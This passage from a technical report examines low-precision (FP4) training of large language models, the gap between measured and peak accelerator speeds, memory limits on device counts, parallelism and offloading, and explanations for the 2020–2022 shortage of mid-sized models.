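Removing any of the four partway through the run made the loss worse. When every linear layer used FP4, training diverged (the loss rose instead of falling).

Nvidia used NVFP4 for two much larger mixture-of-experts models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion. For Ultra, Nvidia took saved copies from three points in the run and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The 4-bit loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the loss of the BF16 copies. This is weaker evidence than a full BF16 run, because each copy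 had already trained on trillions of tokens in FP4, and a brief switch might not undo lasting damage.

Not every developer has moved its training arithmetic to 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the experts' parameters to FP4 after pretraining, to prepare the model for cheaper use, but converting them back to FP8 for the training calculations. The model uses the FP4 parameters directly only when it generates answers during reinforcement learning.

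### Instabilities and failures

Ultra's training diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to keeping the output layer's running gradient sums in BF16 instead of FP32, a change meant to speed up communication between devices. Two auxiliary parts of the model contributed very small gradients to those sums, and BF16's 7 mantissa bits were too few to record them. Engineers fixed the problem by returning to an earlier copy of the model and to FP32 sums.

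Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not prevent it, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause. The company went back to a copy of the model saved at 15 trillion tokens, began the final phase of training early and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

Super trained stably, but the share of its parameters with gradients of exactly zero grew to 7% by the end. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16. Nvidia also tried switching Super to an 8-bit format late in training. Loss improved but test scores did not, so the company kept the 4-bit version.

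Some failures appear only in long tests. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit methods on models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. With the best method, training ran for a trillion tokens and ended with loss less than 1.2% above BF16 on the smaller model and less than 0.81% above on the larger. With every linear layer in FP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of methods settled only well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

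That finding casts doubt on results from shorter runs. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), for example, reports that better handling of outliers cut the loss gap from 0.94% to 0.59%, but the model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on only 60 billion tokens.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a counterexample to the rule about sensitive layers. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model for about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. The model's design normalises its internal values, which may limit outliers.

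### Why a whole run gains less than the peak

A shorter format speeds up only the operations that use it. If those operations take a fraction f of the original run time and become s times as fast, the whole run speeds up by:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Nvidia measured training speed for an 8-billion-parameter model on B200s, where peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as high in FP4. Training ran 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, which implies that f was about 49%. With that value, the formula predicts that even an infinitely fast format would slightly less than double the training speed. For FP4 it predicts a speedup of 1.59, exactly what Nvidia measured. The match is partly luck, because the FP4 run also processed twice as much text at a time and kept four layers in BF16.

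The table applies these measurements to the earlier example of training GPT-3 in 30 days.

| Format | Peak relative to BF16 | Measured speed relative to BF16 | B200s implied by peak | B200s implied by measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 1 | 138 | 138 |
| FP8 | 2 | 1.33 | 69 | 104 |
| FP4 | 4 | 1.59 | 35 | 87 |

Utilisation falls when the peak rises faster than the actual speed. In Nvidia's test, it dropped from 52% of the BF16 peak to about 21% of the FP4 peak. A calculation that uses the FP4 peak with a typical BF16 utilisation will therefore underestimate the number of devices needed.

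*Dory1.0-4B* reports a speed gain of only about 20% from NVFP4. *Quartet II* (2026) reports 85% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. About 60% of the time in that test went to operations that FP4 did not affect. The paper predicts that this share will fall sharply in larger models, where matrix multiplications take up more of the time, so the figure of 87 devices for GPT-3 may be too high.

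Rounding can also make a model learn less from each token, and the extra training needed to catch up offsets some of the speed gain. Wang and colleagues at AMD trained a 20-billion-parameter model in simulated MXFP4. At first it needed 20% more steps than with BF16 to reach the same loss. One cause was oscillation, in which a parameter near the midpoint between two FP4 values keeps flipping between them. Periodically resetting such parameters to their current rounded value cut the extra steps to 5%. The researchers did not measure any speedup, because their chips had no FP4 arithmetic.

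*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports a larger loss gap in an 8-billion-parameter comparison. Loss was about 2.5% above BF16 with MXFP4 and 1.5% above it with NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to make up the one-point difference and match NVFP4. At the same rate, NVFP4 would need almost 60% more tokens to match BF16, which would cancel a 1.59-fold speedup. With a gap of 0.4%, as in Ultra, it would need about 13% more, leaving a net speedup of 1.4. This is a rough extrapolation from one small model, and the near-equal test scores suggest that it overstates the extra tokens needed. Still, the net saving in devices depends on the loss gap as well as on speed.

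Formats cannot keep getting shorter for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. A 2-bit number can take at most four values. Each halving usually doubles peak speed, so two more would raise it fourfold, compared with the factor of 32 that Nvidia attributes to shorter formats in its breakdown of twelve years of progress in running models.

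### Speeds quoted without their format

Nvidia's highest quoted speed for Rubin is 50,000 TFLOP/s, in sparse FP4. That is 12.5 times Rubin's BF16 speed and 50 times the H100's dense BF16 speed, although Rubin is only four times as fast as the H100 when both use dense BF16. By Nvidia's figures, a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs has a speed of 160 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in BF16 and 2,000 × 10¹⁸ in sparse FP4, so a legal limit stated in operations per second has to specify the number format.

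The sparse speeds quoted for Hopper and Blackwell are usually double the dense ones, and comparisons sometimes mix the two. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin has five times the FP4 inference speed of the GB200 and 3.5 times its FP4 training speed. The fivefold figure comes from dividing Rubin's sparse speed by the GB200's dense speed. Comparing the sparse speeds of both gives a factor of 2.5.

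Tom's Hardware's article on Blackwell Ultra has a similar problem. It lists BF16 speeds of 2.25 PFLOP/s (thousand TFLOP/s) for the B200 and 5 PFLOP/s for Blackwell Ultra, but the 5 appears to be a sparse figure. Blackwell Ultra's dense speed is about 2.5 PFLOP/s, which is 11% higher than the B200's rather than more than double.

These mistakes carry over into device counts. Training GPT-3 in 30 days takes 76 Rubins in BF16 at 40% utilisation. Using the 50,000 TFLOP/s figure in the same formula would wrongly give six.

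## How memory sets the smallest number of devices

A training run needs enough devices to finish on time and enough memory across them to hold the model while it trains. The smallest number of devices that can hold the model depends on how many bytes training stores for each parameter and how much memory each device has.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Most developers of large models use Adam, which keeps two running averages, or moments, for each parameter: one of the gradient and one of its square. Adam uses both to choose the size of each change.

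Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what mixed-precision training with Adam has to store:

| Stored value | Format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter, as used in multiplications | 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient | 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the parameter | 32-bit | 4 |
| First moment | 32-bit | 4 |
| Second moment | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 GB of memory to train, although its 16-bit parameters fill only 3 GB. Twelve of the 16 bytes hold 32-bit numbers, so running the multiplications in 8 or 4 bits changes the total very little.

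Sixteen bytes is a convention, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) also follows, but some systems store more and others less. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) counts 20 bytes because it adds a 32-bit copy of the gradients. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 because it leaves out the master copy. Nvidia's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026), come to 18 bytes. Storing the moments in BF16 would cut that to 14, and Nvidia reports a negligible effect on training.

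### The fewest devices that can hold a model

The smallest possible number of devices is the number of parameters times 16 bytes, divided by the memory of one device. In the table, 32 GB is the memory of the larger V100, 80 GB is the memory of the H100 and the larger A100, and 288 GB is the memory of Blackwell Ultra.

| Parameters | Memory for training state | 32 GB devices | 80 GB devices | 288 GB devices |
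|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.32 TB | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 175 billion | 2.8 TB | 88 | 35 | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 500 | 200 | 56 |
| 10 trillion | 160 TB | 5,000 | 2,000 | 556 |

Real systems need more devices than the table shows. In *ZeRO-Infinity*, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the number for a trillion parameters at 800 V100s or 320 A100s, 60% more than the table's figures. Counting 20 bytes per parameter explains less than half of the difference. The rest is presumably for activations and other working data.

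### What activations add

The backward pass uses the activations from the forward pass, so the devices have to keep them until then. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give a formula for the memory they take in each layer:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a text, b is the number of texts in progress, h is the model's width, and a is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step). The second term in the brackets comes from attention, which compares every token with every other, so the memory attention uses grows with the square of the text's length.

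GPT-3 has 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the bracketed terms in the formula add up to 34 + 80, or 114, and the activations for one text take about 275 GB across all the layers. That is about a tenth of the 2,800 GB of training state, but devices usually work on many texts at once. For GPT-2, the activations for 32 texts of about a thousand tokens take 60 GB, more than twice the training state. In Nvidia's example of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, each GPU would need 199.5 GB without any savings, including 131 GB for activations, while an H100 has 80 GB.

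Even after reducing activation memory, Korthikanti and colleagues needed more 80 GB A100s to fit their models than the 16-byte rule gives: 64 rather than 35 for 175 billion parameters, 280 rather than 106 for 530 billion, and 512 rather than 200 for a trillion. A realistic minimum is therefore around two to two and a half times the figure in the table. GPT-3 still fits on 64 A100s, fewer than the 96 used in the earlier Megatron-LM experiment.

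### Splitting the model between devices

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use many devices. Each device holds a complete copy of the model and processes different texts. At the end of every step the devices average their gradients, so every copy gets the same update. Adding devices speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each one needs, so on 32 GB devices data parallelism fails above about 1.4 billion parameters, however many devices are added.

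Sharding removes the duplication by having each device permanently store only a share of the training state, while the devices still process different texts. ZeRO does this in three stages, and FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel) does the same as the third. The table gives the memory per device for a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 devices, and the largest model whose state fits on 64 V100s with 32 GB each. The last three model-size limits come from *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023).

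| What the devices divide up | State per device (GB) | Largest model (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 2 |
| Moments and master copy (stage 1) | 31.4 | 7.6 |
| Gradients as well (stage 2) | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Parameters as well (stage 3) | 1.9 | 128 |

The first two stages add no communication. Ordinary data parallelism already takes two transfers to average the gradients. The devices first add up the gradients, leaving each device with the total for its own share, and then exchange the shares. In the first two stages, the second transfer carries updated parameters instead of gradients. Stage 3 raises communication by 50% because it needs three transfers, one to add up the gradients and two to collect the parameters, once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass.

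These transfers move the same amount of data no matter how little text each device processes. This probably explains why ZeRO-3 gained nothing from doubling the number of devices in the GPT-3 test described earlier.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across several devices, which calculate parts of the same layer. This divides the parameters and much of the activation memory among them. But the devices must pause to combine their partial results four times per layer in each training step, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it across two servers for a 40-billion-parameter model in 2019, each V100 reached only about 5 TFLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak.

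Pipeline parallelism gives each device a group of consecutive layers. Each device sends its results only to the next one in line, so slower links are sufficient. However, devices are idle for part of each batch, because the last device must wait for the first text to reach it, and the first device runs out of work before the last. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting each batch into small pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. With 8 devices and 64 pieces that take equal time, each device is idle for 7 of every 71 time slots, or about 10%.

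Splitting a model's layers across a pipeline of p devices does not reduce the activation memory that the first device needs. That device holds only 1/p of the layers, but it must keep activations for p pieces of the batch at once, which takes as much memory as keeping the activations of every layer for one piece.

Expert parallelism splits the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across devices, so that each device holds only a few. In each layer with experts, the devices make one exchange to send every token to the devices that hold its chosen experts and a second to return the results. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so it makes 116 exchanges in each forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass.

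Mixture-of-experts models need unusually many devices to hold them, because every expert must be in memory even though each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, including its extra module for predicting several tokens ahead, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state fills 137 H100s. A dense model with the same computation per token would fit on 8.

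For very long texts, context parallelism also divides the text between devices. Developers combine these methods. For example, Korthikanti and colleagues split each of GPT-3's layers across 8 GPUs and divided the layers into 8 groups, so each copy of the model used 64 GPUs. A larger run adds copies and uses data parallelism between them.

### Recomputing activations

A device can discard activations and recalculate them during the backward pass. The table shows the effect for GPT-3, per text of 2,048 tokens.

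| Method | Activation memory | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 275 GB | None |
| Recompute part of the attention step | 82 GB | 2.7% more arithmetic |
| Keep only each layer's input | 4.8 GB | 30–40% more time |

Recomputing all the intermediate results adds a second forward pass. A developer with a fixed deadline would need 30–40% more devices to finish on time, so full recomputation lowers the number of devices needed for memory but raises the number needed for speed. Recomputing only the attention step's intermediate results is a much better tradeoff, because they take up a lot of memory but need relatively little arithmetic to produce.

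Nvidia's engineers apply the same idea to DeepSeek-V3. Recomputing a few quick operations saves 42.4 GB per GPU and adds less than 5% more computation. Reordering one multiplication inside the experts saves another 26.3 GB without adding computation, because the software no longer has to keep each expert's output. Together with BF16 moments and some use of the server's main memory, these changes reduce the total from 199.5 GB to under 80 GB.

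### Moving state to main memory or disk

A server's processor (CPU) has its own main memory, which is larger and cheaper than the accelerators' memory, and the server's disks hold even more. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) keeps the master copy and the moments in main memory. The CPU updates the parameters there and converts them to 16 bits for the GPU. Each GPU must still hold all the 16-bit parameters, which limited the method to about 13 billion parameters on one server.

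ZeRO-Infinity removed that limit by moving the parameters to main memory or disk as well. While a GPU works on one operation, the software fetches the parameters for the next few. Each GPU loads only its own share, and the GPUs then exchange shares over the faster links between them.

With this method, one server with 16 V100s could train a trillion-parameter model, and 512 V100s could train one with 32 trillion parameters. Those models would need 500 and 16,000 V100s under the 16-byte rule. On one server, each V100 reached more than 40 TFLOP/s with models of up to 100 billion parameters. On 512 GPUs, each GPU reached 43 TFLOP/s with 10 trillion parameters but only 34 with 20 trillion. It slowed down because main memory had become too small for the activations, so each GPU could process very little text at a time.

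MegaTrain trains a model on one GPU by keeping the whole model in main memory and sending it to the GPU one layer at a time. The GPU has two buffers, so the next layer can arrive while the current one is running. Without the second buffer, speed fell by 31%. An H200 with 141 GB of its own memory and 1.5 TB of main memory trained models of up to 120 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of that size would fill 14 H200s.

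The speed penalty depends on the software and on the connection to main memory. On an A100, Yuan and colleagues measured 122 TFLOP/s for a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 10 for ZeRO-3 with offloading. The relative gap was much smaller on a GH200, an Nvidia package that joins the CPU and GPU with a fast link, where the speeds were 264 and about 143 TFLOP/s.

Offloading is also useful for small adjustments in large runs. In Nvidia's tests, moving some of DeepSeek-V3's activations to main memory cut memory use by 10.7% and training speed by 1.6%. With Qwen3-235B, the freed memory let the engineers stop splitting matrices between GPUs, and training became 15% faster.

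Even with offloading, training a large model takes a lot of computation. At 40 TFLOP/s per GPU, the 16-GPU server would take more than 15 years to train GPT-3. At 250 TFLOP/s, one GH200 would need about seven years to train a 32-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Offloading is therefore most useful for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small amount of text.

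### Why fast links matter as much as capacity

Splitting a model gives each device access to the others' memory, but only at the speed of the links between them. The table lists typical one-way speeds for H100-generation hardware. Where a published figure adds both directions together, the table shows half of it.

| Where the data is | Speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|
| The device's own memory (H200) | 4,800 |
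| Another device in the same server | 450 |
| The server's main memory | 64 |
| A device in another server | 50 |
| Disk | 5–14 |

*ZeRO-Infinity* includes a formula for the effect of slow links. If a device performs I operations for each byte it receives or sends, the link carries B bytes per second, and the device can reach P operations per second, then:

share of time spent computing = (I × B) / (I × B + P)

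For parameters and gradients, I equals the number of tokens the device processes in each step. A V100 that can reach 70 TFLOP/s and processes one text of 1,024 tokens per step spends half its time computing with a 70 GB/s link, but only 15% with a 12 GB/s link. Processing 16 texts per step raises the 15% to 74%, but needs more memory for activations. The formula assumes that the device never computes and communicates at the same time, so software that overlaps the two does better than the formula predicts.

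A device ten times as fast needs links ten times as fast to keep the same share. If link speeds grow more slowly than chip speeds, a developer gets less than the full benefit of faster chips.

### From 8 to 72 devices

A scale-up domain is the group of devices joined by the fastest links. Nvidia's H100 servers have 8 devices in each domain, and its GB200 and Blackwell Ultra racks have 72.

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for the training state of 40 billion parameters. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultras has 20.7 TB, enough for 1.3 trillion parameters. The rack has 32 times as much memory because it has 9 times as many devices, each with 3.6 times as much memory. The limited memory of one server is also one proposed explanation for a shortage of mid-sized models.

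The larger domain helps mixture-of-experts models most, because their tokens often travel between devices. Yan and colleagues measured how long standard software takes to send tokens to the experts.

| Devices sharing the experts | H100 (microseconds) | GB200 (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,265 | 735 |
| 16 | 5,774 | 743 |
| 32 | 8,059 | 769 |
| 64 | 9,164 | 930 |

On H100s, the exchange time more than quadruples between 8 and 16 devices, when tokens first have to leave the server. On GB200s, all 64 devices are in one rack, and the time rises by only a quarter from the first row of the table to the last. When 64 devices share DeepSeek-V3's experts, these exchanges take 40–60% of training time on H100s and around 20% on GB200s, before any tuning.

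Software can hide much of the communication delay. Nvidia reduced the visible delay on H100s to less than 5% of each step by sending tokens for one part of the batch while computing on another. But this takes extra memory, and the communication occupies part of each GPU, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. Nvidia did not need the technique on GB200s.

On H100s, Nvidia's best layout for DeepSeek-V3 divides the layers into 8 groups and the experts in each group among 64 devices, so the smallest run has 512 devices. GB200s have 192 GB of memory each, so 4 groups are enough and the smallest run has 256 devices.

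Google's TPUs have had much larger domains for years. A pod, Google's name for a group of TPUs joined by direct chip-to-chip links, grew from 256 chips with the TPU v2 to 9,216 with Ironwood. An Ironwood pod has 1.77 petabytes of memory, enough for the training state of about 110 trillion parameters. However, each chip links directly only to its six nearest neighbours, so data for more distant chips has to pass through others. The number of devices in a domain is therefore a poor basis for comparing Google's systems with Nvidia's.

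### Memory has grown more slowly than arithmetic

In its 2023 study of 47 accelerators, Epoch AI found that memory capacity doubled about every 4 years (uncertainty range 3 to 6). Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a device reads and writes its own memory, doubled every 4.1 years. Capacity therefore grew 19% a year and bandwidth 18%, compared with 35% for arithmetic speed.

Google's chips show a similar gap at a faster pace. According to Jouppi and colleagues, memory per TPU rose from 16 GiB in the TPU v2 to 192 GiB in Ironwood, and bandwidth rose from 700 to 7,300 GB/s. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) Capacity grew 12-fold and bandwidth about 10-fold in eight years, while BF16 speed grew 50-fold. To run at full speed, a TPU v2 had to perform about 66 operations for each byte it read from memory, while Ironwood has to perform about 316.

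Memory has recently grown faster than computing speed in Nvidia's leading chips. From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, memory grew 3.6-fold and dense 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's trend ends in 2023, so it doesn't include this jump and would be too pessimistic as a forecast for these chips.

### When memory decides the number of devices

The table compares the two minimums for GPT-3. The first assumes a 30-day run at 40% utilisation, as before, and the second uses the 16-byte rule.

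| Chip | Devices to finish in 30 days | Devices to hold the training state |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (32 GB) | 2,420 | 88 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 970 | 35 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 306 | 35 |
| Blackwell Ultra (288 GB) | 121 | 10 |

In every row, meeting the deadline takes more devices than fitting the model in memory does, even if activations double the memory needed. The ratio between the two device counts has fallen from 28 on V100s to 12 on Blackwell Ultras.

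For a dense model, both minimums are proportional to the number of parameters. Setting them equal therefore cancels the parameters and leaves a condition on the amount of text. Memory decides the number of devices when:

tokens < (16 × actual speed per device × run time) / (6 × memory per device)

In a 30-day run at 40% utilisation, memory sets the smallest number of devices only if the model trains on fewer than about 11 billion tokens on A100s, or 24 billion on Blackwell Ultras. Developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, so memory rarely determines how many devices they use. For mixture-of-experts models, the limit is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. Beam's ratio of 21 would raise it to about 500 billion tokens on Blackwell Ultras, still far below the roughly 24 trillion implied by Beam's training compute. Beam's training state would fit on 28 Blackwell Ultras,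 but Reflection used 6,144.

Fine-tuning uses so little text that memory, rather than computing power, can determine how many devices it needs. In 2021, fitting GPT-3 into GPU memory for fine-tuning took 128 V100s, although 16 had enough computing power to finish in a reasonable time. In such cases, more memory per device or better offloading reduces the number of devices needed. In a run with thousands of devices, extra memory mainly improves speed, because the developer can split the model into fewer parts and recompute fewer activations.

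## Did the size of one machine hold back mid-sized models?

Between 2020 and 2022, developers built many small language models and many very large ones, but few in between. One proposed explanation is that training became harder once a model outgrew a single server of 8 or 16 devices. This explanation can be tested against later history.

Derek Jones noticed the shortage of mid-sized models while studying how much compute developers use. His blog post *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (Shape of Code, 2022) shows a distinct gap between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. A few months later, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues narrowed the range to between 20 billion and 70 billion and tried to explain the gap in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022).

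### How unlikely the gap was

Their dataset covers 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. A model qualified if it had over 1,000 citations, historical importance, a record result on a benchmark or an important practical use. They kept only the largest model from each paper.

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the logarithm of model size rises in a straight line over time, with random variation around it. They fitted this line to the data and ran 10,000 simulations. In each, they drew 238 imaginary models with the real publication dates and recorded the widest gap between two groups of at least 10 models. They estimated that the probability of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000.

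The probability of 1 in 100,000 is unreliable. Ten thousand simulations are too few to measure it directly, so it presumably comes from extrapolation. The straight line also fits the data poorly, because model size grew by about 26% a year before 2018 and roughly eightfold a year afterwards. The tiny probability might therefore mean that the line is wrong, rather than that something kept developers away from mid-sized models.

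The result is much weaker for language models alone, where the gap mostly lies. With 71 language models, 12 of them above the gap, the probability is 0.02. That is some evidence against chance, but Jones noticed the gap before anyone tested it, and patterns that attract attention are more likely to look improbable.

The range was never completely empty either. Naver had a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA and Google had a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, but the dataset excludes them because their papers also described larger models. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model of 2021 did not meet the notability criteria. The gap also narrowed, from a factor of 10 at first to 8 after Google's FLAN in 2021 and 3.5 after DeepMind's Chinchilla and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022.

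### Why one server might matter

In that period, the largest model a developer could train had 1 or 2 billion parameters without splitting the model, and around 20 billion if it was split across all the GPUs in a server. To train a larger one, the developer had to move part of the training state out of GPU memory, which slowed training, or split the model across servers.

Links between servers were much slower than links within a server. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports 300 GB/s between GPUs in the same server and 100 GB/s between servers. Since 16 GPUs shared the connection between servers, each had only about 6 GB/s when all used it at once. This is why tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices, ran at less than 5% of peak speed in the two-server test described earlier.

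Developers could avoid most of that slowdown by combining several ways of splitting a model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that no single method was enough for a model with 530 billion parameters. But combining methods took effort because, as Rajbhandari and colleagues explain in *ZeRO-Infinity*, developers had to replace ordinary operations with versions split between GPUs and divide the layers into stages with equal amounts of work.

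Much of this work only has to be done once. A team that does it to go from 20 billion to 40 billion parameters can then reach 60 billion with little further engineering. The effort per parameter is therefore highest just above the limit of one server, which gives developers a reason to stay below the limit or go far beyond it.

According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), EleutherAI used 12 servers with eight 40 GB A100s each and split each copy of the model across eight GPUs. This setup seems to fit the explanation that the size of one machine held the model back, but EleutherAI said it stopped at 20 billion parameters so that people could run the finished model on a single GPU, which a 40-billion-parameter model would not have allowed.

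Nvidia's own tests suggest that splitting a model across servers slowed training little once the software existed. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, A100s reached 43% of their peak with an 18-billion-parameter model split within one server, 44% with 39 billion parameters across two servers, and 45% with 76 billion across four, counting recomputed work. Nvidia published the code in 2021, so the one-time effort needed to use several servers was already falling while the gap existed. Teams still needed the expertise to use the code, and nobody has measured how much effort that took.

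### Other explanations

Developers trained most models, both above and below the gap, on TPUs or Nvidia GPUs that anyone could rent from a cloud company. Jones assumed that models above the gap came from bespoke systems, such as supercomputers, with enough memory for more parameters. Some did, including several Chinese models.

Unequal access to compute is another possible explanation for the lack of mid-sized models, but at best a partial one. Google and OpenAI could afford far larger training runs than universities could, so each group might have trained the largest model its budget allowed. That doesn't explain why rich companies skipped mid-sized models but still trained small ones, such as DeepMind's Retro, which had 7 billion parameters.

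Villalobos and colleagues found the most support for a third explanation, the influence of GPT-3. When OpenAI released it in 2020, it was ten times as large as any earlier language model. Companies that wanted to beat it at generating text mostly built models at least as large. Researchers with other aims, such as testing a new method or covering a less common language, could work with much smaller ones. In the dataset, models above the gap were usually notable for setting records in English or Chinese text generation, while those below had more varied purposes.

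This explanation has a problem too, because no gap followed Word2vec, an earlier language system that was also ten times as large as its predecessors. GPT-3 may have been different because it raised training costs sharply and appeared when researchers had begun to expect larger models to perform better.

The researchers were confident that the one-server limit existed and imposed a fixed burden, but unsure whether the burden was large enough to create the gap. They also wrote to people who trained mid-sized models, and none mentioned the limit on training as a major factor in choosing a size. That is fairly strong evidence that the limit did not cause the gap, because these people would have faced the burden themselves.

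### How newer hardware moves the limit

The largest model one machine can train depends on its devices' combined memory. The table shows the largest model whose training state fits, calculated by dividing that memory by 16 bytes per parameter. The last column shows that result divided by 2 to 2.5 to leave room for activations and other working data, a range that Korthikanti and colleagues' experiments imply.

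| Machine | Total memory | Training state only (billion parameters) | With working data (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 16 V100s (32 GB each) | 512 GB | 32 | 13–16 |
| Server with 8 A100s (80 GB each) | 640 GB | 40 | 16–20 |
| Server with 8 Blackwell Ultras (288 GB each) | 2.3 TB | 144 | 58–72 |
| Rack with 72 Blackwell Ultras | 20.7 TB | 1,296 | 520–650 |

For the A100 server, the estimate agrees with Nvidia's finding that tensor parallelism worked well up to about 20 billion parameters but not beyond that. With eight Blackwell Ultras, the limit rises from the bottom of the old gap to the top. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs takes 140 GB on each, which is more memory than an H100 has but less than half of what a Blackwell Ultra has.

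Even GPT-3 fits in a 72-device rack with plenty of room. If the size of one machine did cause the gap in mid-sized models, the same effect would now discourage developers from training models slightly above 500 or 600 billion parameters.

### What happened after 2022

Mid-sized models soon appeared. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented a model with 50.6 billion parameters, near the middle of the gap. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes training it in about 53 days on 512 A100s rented from Amazon. The model's training state takes about 810 GB, two and a half times the memory of one rented server.

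Bloomberg chose its model's size by applying the Chinchilla scaling laws to its budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours. These formulas, published in 2022, divide compute between a larger model and more text. Two versions of them gave sizes of 53 billion and 50 billion parameters. The memory of one server did not affect the choice, because Amazon's software could already spread a model over many servers. Bloomberg used it to shard each copy across 128 GPUs.

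The ready-made software saved engineering work, but each GPU reached 102 TFLOP/s, about a quarter less than Nvidia achieved with models of similar size. Some of the difference probably comes from the cloud network and from Bloomberg's GPUs, which had half as much memory as Nvidia's.

By 2024 developers also had 32-billion-parameter models such as the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) tested. These few examples show that working in this range had become practical, but not that the gap has closed statistically. A dataset that keeps only the largest model from each paper could miss models like Qwen's.

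Sharding made splitting a model across servers much easier. *A Comparative Analysis of Distributed Training Strategies for GPT-2* (2024) notes that sharding works with many kinds of model without significant changes to their code, and *LoCo* (2024) calls it the default solution for training large models. The training software described in *TorchTitan* (2024) shards models across all available GPUs by default.

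Sharding can also be nearly as fast as more complicated methods when each device has enough text to process. In Nvidia's tests with GPT-3 on 384 A100s, combining tensor and pipeline parallelism was only 6% faster than sharding. The gap was much wider in the larger tests described earlier, so developers of very large runs still have a reason to combine methods. A team training a 50-billion-parameter model on a few hundred GPUs may not need to.

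The memory of one machine can still influence a model's size, because developers may want a model that fits on one machine to keep down the cost of running it. *Compute-intensive models*, a list compiled by Epoch AI, quotes Nvidia as saying that it sized its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 to run in FP8 on one server with eight H100s. EleutherAI made a similar choice in 2022, when it sized a model of about 20 billion parameters to run on a single GPU.

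### The prediction about 10 trillion parameters

Reasoning that memory can limit model size, Villalobos and colleagues also predicted that dense models with more than 10 trillion parameters would probably need larger supercomputers, several supercomputers working together, or memory outside the GPUs. Their evidence was that Nvidia had trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs and that Summit, then the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer, had nine times as many.

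But one copy of Nvidia's model filled only 512 of the 3,072 GPUs, and the system used six copies to train faster. At 512 GPUs per trillion parameters, 27,648 of Nvidia's 80 GB A100s would have enough memory for a model with 54 trillion parameters. Summit's older V100s have only 16 GB each, so the same number could hold about 11 trillion. The prediction was therefore about right for Summit, but for a different reason than the one given.

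Larger clusters soon removed this limit. Meta trained the dense Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which by the same ratio could hold a model with 32 trillion parameters. Meta's cluster had 41% fewer GPUs than Summit but three times as much GPU memory. About 1,420 Blackwell Ultras, or 20 racks, could hold a model with 10 trillion parameters. Training could also use memory outside the GPUs, as ZeRO-Infinity did in 2021 when it ran a model of that size on 512 V100s.

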